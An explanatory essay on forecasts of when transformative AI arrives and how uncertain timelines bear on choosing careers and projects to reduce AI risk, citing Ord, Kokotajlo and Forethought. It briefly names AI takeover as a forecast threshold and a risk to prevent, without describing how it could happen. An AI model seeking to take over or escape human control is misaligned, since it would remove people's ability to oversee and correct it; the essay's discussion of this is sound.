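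Ord's *Broad Timelines* discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median year is 2030, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's forecast is for AI that is capable of taking over the world and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has given a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

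Some people at AI companies expect faster progress. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. That could happen well before AI does nearly all intellectual work elsewhere.

A survey that Ord cites asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, a milestone near the end of the transition. Their combined 80% intervals ran from years to centuries. Taken at face value, the forecasts imply the transition could last less than one presidential term or longer than a human life.

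The end of the transition may also lag behind the technology, because firms and governments take time to adopt it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, predicts that the later AI research is automated, the slower progress will be afterwards. One reason is that if each improvement is harder to make, AI takes longer both to reach that point and to advance beyond it. Early automation would then leave less time both before and after it.

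### Choosing work without knowing the date

A short transition favours work that can take effect soon. Forethought suggests detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques. It estimates that researchers and policymakers who can start at once may do most to prevent an AI takeover if AI research is automated within a few years. Donors may do more if it takes until about 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly.

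A long transition leaves time to train students or support candidates for junior office who may later hold senior office. Forethought also thinks that efforts to make the future better in other ways, such as preventing coups or improving public debate, probably have the most effect if there are more than ten years left. These comparisons each assume a particular date, so one still has to weight them by how likely that date is.

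In discussing careers in *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. He sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so the risk of being too late lowers the book's expected value by only about a fifth. Kokotajlo's forecast implies a higher risk, with a 63% chance that AI reaches his threshold by the end of the next presidential term, in January 2033. A project that takes effect then, and is worthless if AI gets there first, has to be about 2.7 times as valuable as one that takes effect immediately to have the same expected value.

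That standard is demanding, but some projects meet it. Ord helped found Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI.

In an August 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work for a short transition has some advantages, such as being more concrete and more neglected, but he still recommends a mixture of work for short and longer transitions. One person can't easily follow two careers, but a group can have some members write next year's safety rules while others train the officials who will enforce them in 2035.

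The length of the transition is also partly a choice. Anthropic's research institute is asking whether companies and governments could slow the spread of AI in particular sectors, as central banks use interest rates to slow inflation. If they could, a few extra years might allow a treaty to take effect or a new regulator to start work before AI made it much harder for people to insist on either.
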